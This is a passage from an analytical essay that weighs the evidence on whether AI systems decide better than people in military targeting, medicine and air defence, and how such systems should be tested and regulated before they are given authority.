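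The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results makes it look a little better than it is. If six equally good tools each made 30 plans, and 85% of such plans were viable in the long run, the best of the six would typically score about 93%. This effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 points.

This is good evidence that software can plan from an unfamiliar briefing under pressure better than people who are unprepared for the task. Wars put people in that position, and Arkin's argument implies that machines will have the advantage there. The evidence is weaker that software would outperform experienced staff doing familiar work. The Air Force also scored the plans without anyone carrying them out, and producing them is only one of 13 steps in its planning model. Ohlund said none of the tools was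 ready for operational use.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Field evidence about civilian deaths is even scarcer. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. With The Intercept, it compared the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

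| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

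Even that rise may be partly due to chance. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. If the true risk had not changed, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four.

The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time, which is a bigger difficulty. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also increased its use of private contractors.

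To measure Maven's effect, we would need to know how many civilians would have died per strike under the looser rules without it. The observed figure was 0.52. If it would have been 0.8 without Maven, Maven reduced deaths per strike by about a third, but if it would have been 0.4, Maven increased them by almost 30%. We can't tell which from the observed figure alone. Some of the "before" strikes may also have taken place after the rules changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either.

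Shabibi (2026) acknowledges in *Maven's dawn* that the Pentagon hasn't disclosed which of the 153 strikes used Maven. If half of them didn't, the average would show only about half of Maven's effect, good or bad. Maven could also have affected the number of strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets. Total civilian deaths could then rise even if targets were identified more accurately in each strike.

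The death counts are also uncertain. The minimum for these four years totals 104, but an older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. That page counts only deaths that had fair reporting or that US forces had confirmed. The newer comparison probably includes weaker reports, or Airwars has revised its records. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* adds that other countries also bomb Somalia, and that researchers may attribute some of those countries' strikes to the United States.

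Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to claims that it did. But a moderate reduction in harm would not have shown up in these data, so they aren't evidence that Maven made things worse. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed to the rise.

### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013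 and 2016.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report, based on US officials, that an investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. The cause of the mistake is still disputed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, blames ageing target databases and a missed note that the building was a school. Critics blame too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek.

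Some people conclude from these few facts that AI let the military attack so many places so quickly that nobody had time to notice an old database entry. Others conclude from the same facts that the military used too little AI, because an automatic check against a public map could have flagged the school for a person to review. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour such a check. A program that compares satellite images over time might also have detected the new wall. If the database was wrong and nobody checked it, people working more slowly without AI might have hit the same building.

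To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to establish who or what proposed the target, whether that person or system could see the note, and how long anyone spent reviewing the target. They would also need to know how often planners caught similar errors with and without the software. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to the White House, which described all of them as legitimate. If the school was the only mistake, the error rate was less than 0.01%, but news organisations have reported the destruction of other civilian buildings.

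### What a real comparison would need

An army could test identification in an exercise, where the organisers decide which trucks carry soldiers and which carry families. They would give the same intelligence to analysts alone, to the software alone and to analysts with the software, and record both wrong targets and missed ones. The proportion of real targets should match what analysts see in war. The exercise should include schools beside bases, database entries years out of date, and images from a sensor the developers haven't seen. People outside the company and the unit should score the results without knowing who made each choice. The organisers should also run the test at more than one pace, because software that does better than analysts when everyone has 72 seconds may do worse when analysts have a day.

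Measuring civilian harm would require real operations. The army could keep its strike rules fixed and introduce the software at different headquarters in random order. Armies rarely introduce software everywhere at once, and nobody knows which group's strikes would be safer, so withholding the tool at random is less callous than it may sound. Each headquarters would log every proposed target, including those it rejected.

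Detecting a fall from one harmful strike in five to one in seven would take about 680 strikes in each group, assuming the strikes are independent. Across both groups, the Somalia comparison had only about a sixth as many strikes as that would require, so it would have been too small to detect such a change even if the rules had stayed the same. The war with Iran easily had enough strikes.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Armies have a good reason to hide some results, since an enemy who knew that a program fails in snow or from a certain angle could exploit that. But outsiders with security clearance could check the test and publish the error rates without describing the conditions that cause the errors. Disclosure is now decreasing in some places. US Africa Command stopped sharing information about civilian harm from its strikes in 2025, according to Common Dreams.

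Official findings can also take a long time to appear. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon accepted in a report that became public in August 2026 that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. A study that stopped collecting data after six months would probably have used much lower official numbers for those strikes.

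The last obstacle is that armies often don't know whom they have killed or what happened to the people they spared. Africa Command claimed that 110 strikes in Somalia had killed 800 terrorists. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International, quoted in The Intercept (2019), found it implausible that none of the dead were civilians. Checking a random sample of the dead would be dangerous or impossible in much of Somalia. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths there since 2007, while Airwars' estimate is 18 to 33 times as high. Even if software halved the number of civilians killed, that difference would be smaller than the gap between these two figures.

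## Does keeping a person in the decision make it better?

Few organisations that use these machines propose to let them decide alone. Judges, the clinicians in Nairobi and the IDF's officers all keep the final say. The usual alternative to letting the machine decide is therefore a person who has its advice, but most claims compare the machine with a person working unaided.

Suppose doctors are right in 70% of cases, a program in 80%, and doctors who use the program in 84%. The developer can truthfully say that the program outperforms doctors, but a hospital that let it decide alone would make more mistakes than one whose doctors used it. The developer's claim would still be true if doctors who used the program were right in only 76% of cases, but then the hospital would make fewer mistakes by letting the program decide alone.

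### When a pair beats both of its members

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. This is possible only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them is wrong.

Suppose a doctor and a program each answer yes or no for the same 100 patients. Both are right about 60, only the program is right about 20, only the doctor is right about 10, and both are wrong about 10. They disagree about 30 patients, and the doctor has the final say.

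| What the doctor does about disagreements | Right to overrule | Wrong to overrule | Patients the pair gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules it 12 times at random | 4 | 8 | 76 |
| Overrules it 12 times, with some idea of when it is wrong | 8 | 4 | 84 |
| Overrules it only when it is wrong | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The doctors in the middle two rows are equally good at diagnosis and overrule the program equally often. They differ only in how well they can tell when it is wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. If the machine is more accurate than the person, and the person never rejects an answer they both gave, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right.

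Improving on a machine's decisions by overruling it gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, a program is right about 95 and a doctor is right about 70, including three of the program's five mistakes. They would disagree about 31 patients, and the doctor would be right about only three of them. To get better results than the program alone, a doctor who overruled it in all three cases could wrongly overrule it at most twice.

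### What experiments on pairs have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with a machine did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. The gain over people alone was 0.64 on Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference.

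| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than the machine | +0.46 |
| Machine better than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

One team in the review ran the same experiment on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the machine 73% and the pair 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the machine 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A simpler explanation may also be that people who mostly stick to their own answers end up near their own score, so when they already outscore the machine, a few good changes are enough for the pair to beat either one alone.

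When a machine judges better than people, a person working with the machine usually does worse than the machine alone. This weakens the argument that keeping a person involved improves accuracy. But in more than 95% of the systems reviewed, the person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, where a program selected which scans needed a second reader.

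Newer models haven't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the machine alone (−0.35). Pairs that divided the work did better, although the researchers warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that tested the machine alone, so more than 90% can't be used to tell whether the person added anything.

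Medical trials mostly fit this pattern. On the Boston study's unpublished cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored well below the model alone. Those physicians took part in a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors consulted the AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors did better with either method than with conventional resources, but neither method clearly beat the AI alone.

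Combining human and AI judgment can offer a large potential gain in accuracy even when no tested method reliably achieves it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and AI on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. The AI alone judged 65.3% of the items correctly, and committees of people were right on another 12.7% that the AI got wrong. Always choosing the correct judgment when either had it would therefore have given 78.0% accuracy. None of the methods tested for combining the two worked consistently across tasks, and people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors than people without it.

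When separate answers are pooled, no one needs to know who is wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone because people and models made different mistakes. However, doctors have to diagnose each case themselves, which removes much of the time saving.

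A person advised by an ordinary model can also outperform both the model alone and people alone, a result called complementarity. In a stock-ordering experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who received a language model's recommendations scored about 10% higher than the better of the model alone and people without it. A hospital or an army can't assume that its own pairs of people and models will do as well, or that they will fail.

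### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms that automation bias can take, errors of omission and errors of commission. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no warning, and an error of commission by following the machine's wrong instruction, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

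Training physicians to evaluate AI output critically doesn't seem to fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included such training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference after adjustment was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

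But no group worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have unaided. A tool that was wrong half the time would also be unusually inaccurate.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians to answer skin-disease questions unaided, then showed them a program's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from simply thinking again. The published counts imply that the program alone was right 87.5% of the time, and that physicians would have reached 94% if they had always known whether to trust their own answer or the program's.

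The physicians accepted the program's correct answer in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 65% of the cases where the program was wrong. They switched to the program's wrong answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported it, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, but they are evidence that citing sources, a popular safeguard, can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

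The harm from automation bias depends on how often the machine is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, participants abandoned a correct judgment for the program's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments and corrected their own mistake in only 29. In a trial of a different program, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance corrected 477 of 5,264 readings and made 32 worse. Both studies show automation bias, but the second program clearly did more good than harm.

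Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. Campagner and colleagues examined seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians' initial answers or the AI's advice. The clinicians' initial answers were slightly more accurate than the AI in all three, while the AI was more accurate in the other four. In the combined counts from those four, clinicians who were initially wrong rejected correct advice 66% of the time, while clinicians who were initially right accepted wrong advice 14% of the time.

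By Campagner and colleagues' counts, the clinicians often went against the AI, but they were wrong more often than right when they did. This seems closer to the opposite of the paper's explanation for the failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. If a hospital had responded to these results by urging its staff to be more sceptical of the AI, their decisions would probably have got worse.

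People can also ignore a machine for good reason. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers protected applicants from an arbitrary choice of model, but they may also have given the scores too little weight to benefit from them. The experiment can't settle whether they did, because there is no correct answer for who deserves a place.

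### Do people lose the skill to catch errors?

If people are relied on to catch a machine's mistakes, they need to stay good at the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using a program to detect growths in the bowel. The clinics then switched the program on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

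The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the program was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the program. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

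Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to have lost a skill in three months. They knew when the program was off and may have become less attentive on those days. Changes in the mix of patients may also explain part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

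A prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a detection program. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the program and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the program, but showed no clear lasting gain or loss. The trial isn't precise enough to rule out a moderate decline, so skill loss remains a reasonable worry, though the evidence is mixed.

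If the Polish result is right, it also affects how researchers should test machines. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using a program and 34% with its help, but their unaided rate then falls to 22%. A trial that compares days with and without the program will show a gain of 12 points, although the gain over the original rate is only six. Researchers therefore have to measure the human baseline in people who don't yet depend on the machine.

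### What is the person there to do?

Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. In a 2022 article, the scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. The policies assume that people will notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, though the evidence gives little reason to expect this. The requirement makes a flawed tool look safe, so an agency can adopt it without showing that it should use the tool at all. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person overseeing the algorithm instead of on the agency or the developer.

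Experiments give this argument some support. Lee and colleagues cite work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. They also cite experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other aims. A score could therefore improve someone's predictions and still lead to decisions that policymakers didn't want. The Army's untested reliance on Patriot crews also fits Green's account, as does the reprimand its inquiry recommended afterwards.

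Defenders of human oversight can reply that people know things the data leave out. Lee and colleagues report that staff at Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff decisions also reduced the gap in how often Black and white children were referred for investigation, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. But discretion doesn't always help. Kentucky's bail judges overrode recommendations for lenient bail more often when the defendant was Black.

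Apart from average accuracy, another reason to keep a person in the decision is that a patient or defendant can ask that person for reasons, make a complaint against them and appeal to someone else. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that an identified, licensed clinician is responsible for an unaided diagnosis, whereas responsibility for an algorithm's output is spread across the developers, the hospital and the people who use it. Someone could reasonably accept a few more errors in return for decisions they can challenge.

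Having people in charge doesn't guarantee better decisions. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran Post Office branches. Kahn and colleagues describe how those in charge kept trusting the system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. The accused needed someone who was willing to doubt the system and had the power to stop the prosecutions.

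Accountability and appeal don't always require a person to decide every case first. If a program wrongly refuses a loan, a person can review the refusal and reverse it. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so any human check has to come beforehand, when there may be little time. An officer who has 72 seconds to approve a target can be held responsible for the result, but may have had no real chance to prevent it.

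## What should be shown before a machine is given authority to decide?

If the person overseeing a machine has no real chance to stop a mistake, an organisation has to test the machine before giving it authority. No single test is enough, because a machine can pass on old records but fail on live cases, or do well on average but badly with one group of patients. The organisation can start with tests that can't hurt anyone, so that a bad machine fails early and does little harm.

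### From a written claim to a live trial

The organisation should first write down the comparative claim and its loss function, which sets how much each kind of error counts, before anyone has seen results. A bail score can look better or worse than a judge depending on its threshold, so a developer who picks the measure afterwards can often find one on which the machine wins. The developer shouldn't choose the loss function, because the people who would suffer from the errors are better placed to say how bad each kind is.

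Next, researchers should measure how well staff decide without the machine, including on night shifts and crowded days, with the information and colleagues they normally have. They should do this before staff get used to the machine, because unaided performance may drop later. Sometimes this baseline will be reason enough to end the project. If staff rarely make the error in question, a machine has little to add, and if they make it often, a checklist or an extra nurse may be a cheaper solution.

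The machine should then go through a silent trial at the site where it would work. Good results from elsewhere aren't enough; the kidney model's accuracy fell to chance on live cases. A silent trial also shows how often the machine and the staff disagree. If they rarely disagree, giving the machine authority would change few decisions.

Only a prospective trial can show what happens when people act on the machine's decisions. If the aim is to show that the machine is no worse than people, the planners have to fix the non-inferiority margin in advance, since almost any result will fall within a margin chosen later. They also have to run the trial unusually carefully, because carelessness tends to make the two groups look alike. This hides a benefit in an ordinary trial but can hide harm in a non-inferiority trial.

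In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups. They also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That is less than 1% of the total, but it matters because treatment failed for only 196 patients. A cautious rule for a non-inferiority trial would be to check whether the machine still passes if its missing patients are assumed to have done badly.

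Besides good average results, a machine should have to meet separate limits on errors for particular groups and on disasters. Suppose a triage tool under-triages 10% of seriously ill patients, the same as the nurses. It could still be under-triaging 9% of the patients who speak the local language and 19% of the one in ten who don't. Disasters need their own limit because, although a loss function could in theory give them enough weight, people find it hard to agree on very large weights, and a limit is easier to check.

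A machine that passes a trial should get authority only under the conditions of that trial. If the trial included only adults, a nurse should still decide for children. Recorded facts, such as age, should determine which cases the machine decides. The machine's confidence should not, because it can report high confidence in a wrong answer about an unfamiliar case.

The organisation should also decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the machine. After a year, the organisation may have reassigned the staff who used to do the work, and the managers who approved the machine won't want to admit a mistake. Someone needs the authority to switch the machine off without committee approval, and enough people need to stay in practice to take over. Leaving a random share of cases to people would keep them in practice and preserve a comparison group.

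An update can introduce errors that the old version didn't make, even if the new version is better on average. Each update therefore needs a new test, though not always a new trial.

### A triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants a program to decide how long each adult in its emergency department can wait. Nurses would still examine patients and enter notes, but wouldn't approve each decision. The department receives 200 patients a day, and 20% of them are seriously ill. Nurses under-triage 10% of the seriously ill patients and over-triage 19% of the others, close to the rates for the original nurses in the Hong Kong study.

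The margin should come from the loss function. Suppose the developer expects the tool to reduce over-triage from 19% to 15%. If 800 of every 1,000 arrivals aren't seriously ill, this would prevent 32 cases of over-triage. If the hospital and its patients consider a case of under-triage eight times as bad as a case of over-triage, preventing those 32 cases justifies at most four extra cases of under-triage. Four is 2% of the 200 seriously ill patients, so the margin is two percentage points. The trial must also confirm the fall in over-triage, because without it there's no reason to accept any increase in under-triage.

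If the tool and the nurses are equally good, the number of seriously ill patients needed in each group is about

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 1.282)² / d²,

where p is the under-triage rate and d is the margin. The constants set a 2.5% risk of passing a tool that is worse by the whole margin, and a 90% chance of passing one that is as good as the nurses.

| Margin | Under-triage rate to rule out | Seriously ill patients in each group | All arrivals, both groups |
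|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15% | 760 | 7,600 |
| 2 points | 12% | 4,730 | 47,300 |
| 1 point | 11% | 18,900 | 189,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, so researchers may be strongly tempted to choose a generous one. But if the tool were even two percentage points worse than the nurses, this department would under-triage about 290 more seriously ill patients a year. A tool that is clearly better than the nurses can pass with far fewer patients. If its true under-triage rate were 8%, about 1,070 seriously ill patients in each group would be enough with the two-point margin.

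Switching between the tool and the nurses for every patient would be impractical, so the hospital could randomise 12-hour shifts. Patients on the same shift share staff and crowding, which makes their results slightly alike. With 20 seriously ill patients per shift and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.01, or 1.19, times as many patients. That brings it to about 56,000 arrivals, or roughly nine months in this department. A trial across several hospitals could finish sooner and would give a more general answer.

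Even this trial would be too small to show that the worst errors are rare. If 1% of arrivals need treatment immediately, the tool would decide for only about 280 of them. Even if it sent none of them to the waiting room, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, by the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 such patients without an error, which means 300,000 arrivals. Ten departments of this size could collect them in about five months by running the tool silently. Until then, nurses should send anyone in obvious danger straight to a doctor, and the tool shouldn't be able to reverse that.

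Small groups raise the same difficulty. If one in ten of the seriously ill patients needs an interpreter, the trial cannot reliably rule out an increase of up to about six percentage points in that group's under-triage rate. The planners could recruit more such patients from other hospitals, or leave their triage to nurses until there is better evidence.

After the handover, the department would see about 1,217 seriously ill patients a month and expect to under-triage 122 of them. It could agree to withdraw the tool if more than 153 were under-triaged in any month. If the true rate stayed at 10%, that would happen by chance about once in 60 years. If the rate rose to 14%, the department would have about a 92% chance of detecting the rise within a month. But if it rose to 12%, the limit that the hospital had accepted, detection would take about four months on average. A rule that also included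 counts over longer periods would allow the department to detect a slow decline sooner.

Testing an update can be much cheaper, because the old and new versions can assess the same patients while only the old one decides. What matters is how often exactly one version under-triages a patient. If that happens with 2% of seriously ill patients, ruling out a one-point increase takes

(1.96 + 1.282)² × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 2,100

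seriously ill patients, or less than two months of arrivals. The hospital should still compare every version with the original nurses. If it compared each one only with the last and allowed one extra point each time, ten updates could double the under-triage rate without a single failed test.

### An automatic air defence mode

An army can't run a randomised trial with real missile attacks, so it has to rely on simulation, exercises and strict limits on use. Suppose it wants a battery to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, with a crew that can stop a launch but doesn't have to approve it. The alternative is a properly trained crew that authorises every shot.

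The claim needs a loss function that weighs missiles against aircraft. Automatic fire is the better choice if

g × V × number of missiles > e × number of friendly sorties,

where g is the extra share of missiles it stops, V is how bad it is to let a missile through compared with shooting down a friendly aircraft, and e is the extra risk to a friendly aircraft on each sortie.

Testing can estimate g and e but not V, and the decision can depend on V. Suppose automatic fire stops an extra 10% of missiles (g), adds a 1 in 20,000 risk per sortie of shooting down a friendly aircraft (e), and letting a missile through is as bad as losing an aircraft (V = 1). Automatic fire is then worthwhile only if there is at least one missile for every 2,000 friendly sorties. Iraq in 2003 had about one for every 4,500, so crew control would have been better. But if letting a missile through is ten times as bad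 as losing an aircraft (V = 10), the threshold falls to one in 20,000, and automatic fire would have been better.

Restricting when the mode is on could matter more than improving the software. With these invented rates, leaving it on throughout the 30 days in Iraq would have stopped about 0.9 extra missiles and hit about two extra friendly aircraft. If the crew had instead turned it on for only 15 minutes around each of the nine attacks, or 0.3% of the time, the battery would have stopped just as many missiles, provided that every warning arrived in time. The expected number of extra aircraft hit would have fallen to about 0.006 if flights were spread evenly. Debris and radar interference might make mistakes more likely during an attack, but even a twentyfold increase would raise the number only to 0.13.

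Simulation is the best way to estimate how many extra missiles the mode would stop. Crews and software can face the same simulated raids, including some too large for any test range. But the simulator's designers may overlook the same situations as the software engineers. If nobody has thought of a friendly aircraft that resembles a missile on radar, the simulation won't include one. Engineers should therefore use the simulator to predict the results of a live exercise. If the exercise produces many more mistakes than they predicted, the simulator isn't good enough to support a handover.

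The exercise would use batteries with disconnected launchers and real friendly traffic. Showing an error rate as low as Patriot needed in Iraq takes about 1.23 million sorties without a mistake. Ten batteries that each watched 1,000 flights a day would reach that number in four months. But most of those flights would be airliners on regular routes with working transponders, and repeating such easy cases adds very little evidence. The organisers would have to include fighters returning fast and low, aircraft that don't answer IFF, broken data links and interference between radars. A failure must also block approval until someone fixes it; nobody fixed the IFF failures before the war in Iraq.

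The rules for using the mode should account for what the tests couldn't settle. The battery could require a launch warning from a second sensor, and return to crew control after 15 minutes or if its IFF or data link fails. After the Iraq shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and the army could block automatic fire into them. An enemy might learn where the corridors are and attack through them, so the army would have to move them.

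If the battery shot down a friendly aircraft, every battery with the same software should go back to firing only with the crew's approval until investigators found the cause. This would preserve some defence against missiles, unlike shutting the batteries down. The software should also record what it detected and why it fired, because the Defense Science Board often had too little data to identify the exact causes of the 2003 incidents.

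### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on such weapons and covers much of this sequence. It requires the armed forces to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, certify that operators have the right training, and watch for changes that call for more testing. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires new approval.

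The air defence mode would probably not need that approval. The directive exempts weapons that work under an operator's supervision and fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Exempt weapons must still be tested. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

The directive doesn't require systems to be compared with people. It requires officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but doesn't specify those levels, and it has a senior official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS argues that the definition of a weapon system needs updating so that it can include the whole process of finding and striking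 a target.

The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. The deadline passed on September 3, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range and standard methods of testing military AI, but it doesn't mention a human baseline either.

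Rules also need people to enforce them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the Pentagon's test office less able to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Some of the remaining staff had to assess weapons outside their expertise, and they told GAO that the military was more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. In October, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covered another report by a congressional watchdog and cited officials as saying that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its guidelines.

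### Medical and European rules

Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the agency recommends studies in which doctors read the same images with and without the software's help. Those studies include a human baseline, but they test doctors using the software rather than software with the authority to decide on its own.

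In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers report results for different patient groups and plan how to monitor a device after release. Its final guidance on updates, from December 2024, lets a maker get advance approval for planned changes and the tests each must pass. That is a sensible way to retest software that changes often. But comparing each new device with an earlier one could allow the same gradual decline as comparing each new version of the triage tool with an earlier version.

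The EU AI Act classes emergency triage tools as high-risk, along with systems that help courts apply the law. Developers must test these systems against measures and thresholds they set beforehand, state their accuracy in the instructions, make human oversight possible and monitor them in use. A substantial change requires a new assessment. But the thresholds don't have to refer to human performance, and the Act doesn't apply to military systems. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

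Researchers also have reporting guidelines, which specify what a published study should include. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale tests of decision support with live patients, CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials, and STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. These guidelines make weak studies easier to spot, but they don't require hospitals to run stronger ones.

| Rule or guideline | What it covers | Does it require a comparison with people? |
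|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No |
| FDA rules and guidance | Medical devices sold in the US | Not in general, though the FDA recommends one for some scan-reading software |
| EU AI Act | High-risk civilian systems in the EU | No |
| DECIDE-AI | Reports of early live tests | No |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of randomised trials | No, though a trial needs a comparison group, which may be people |
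| STARD-AI | Reports of diagnostic accuracy | No |

A machine could therefore meet any of these requirements without anyone knowing whether it decides better than the people it would replace. That may be reasonable for a tool that only advises, or for a job that people can't do at all. But it is a serious gap when the machine is to be given authority because its judgment is supposedly better.

### How high should the bar be?

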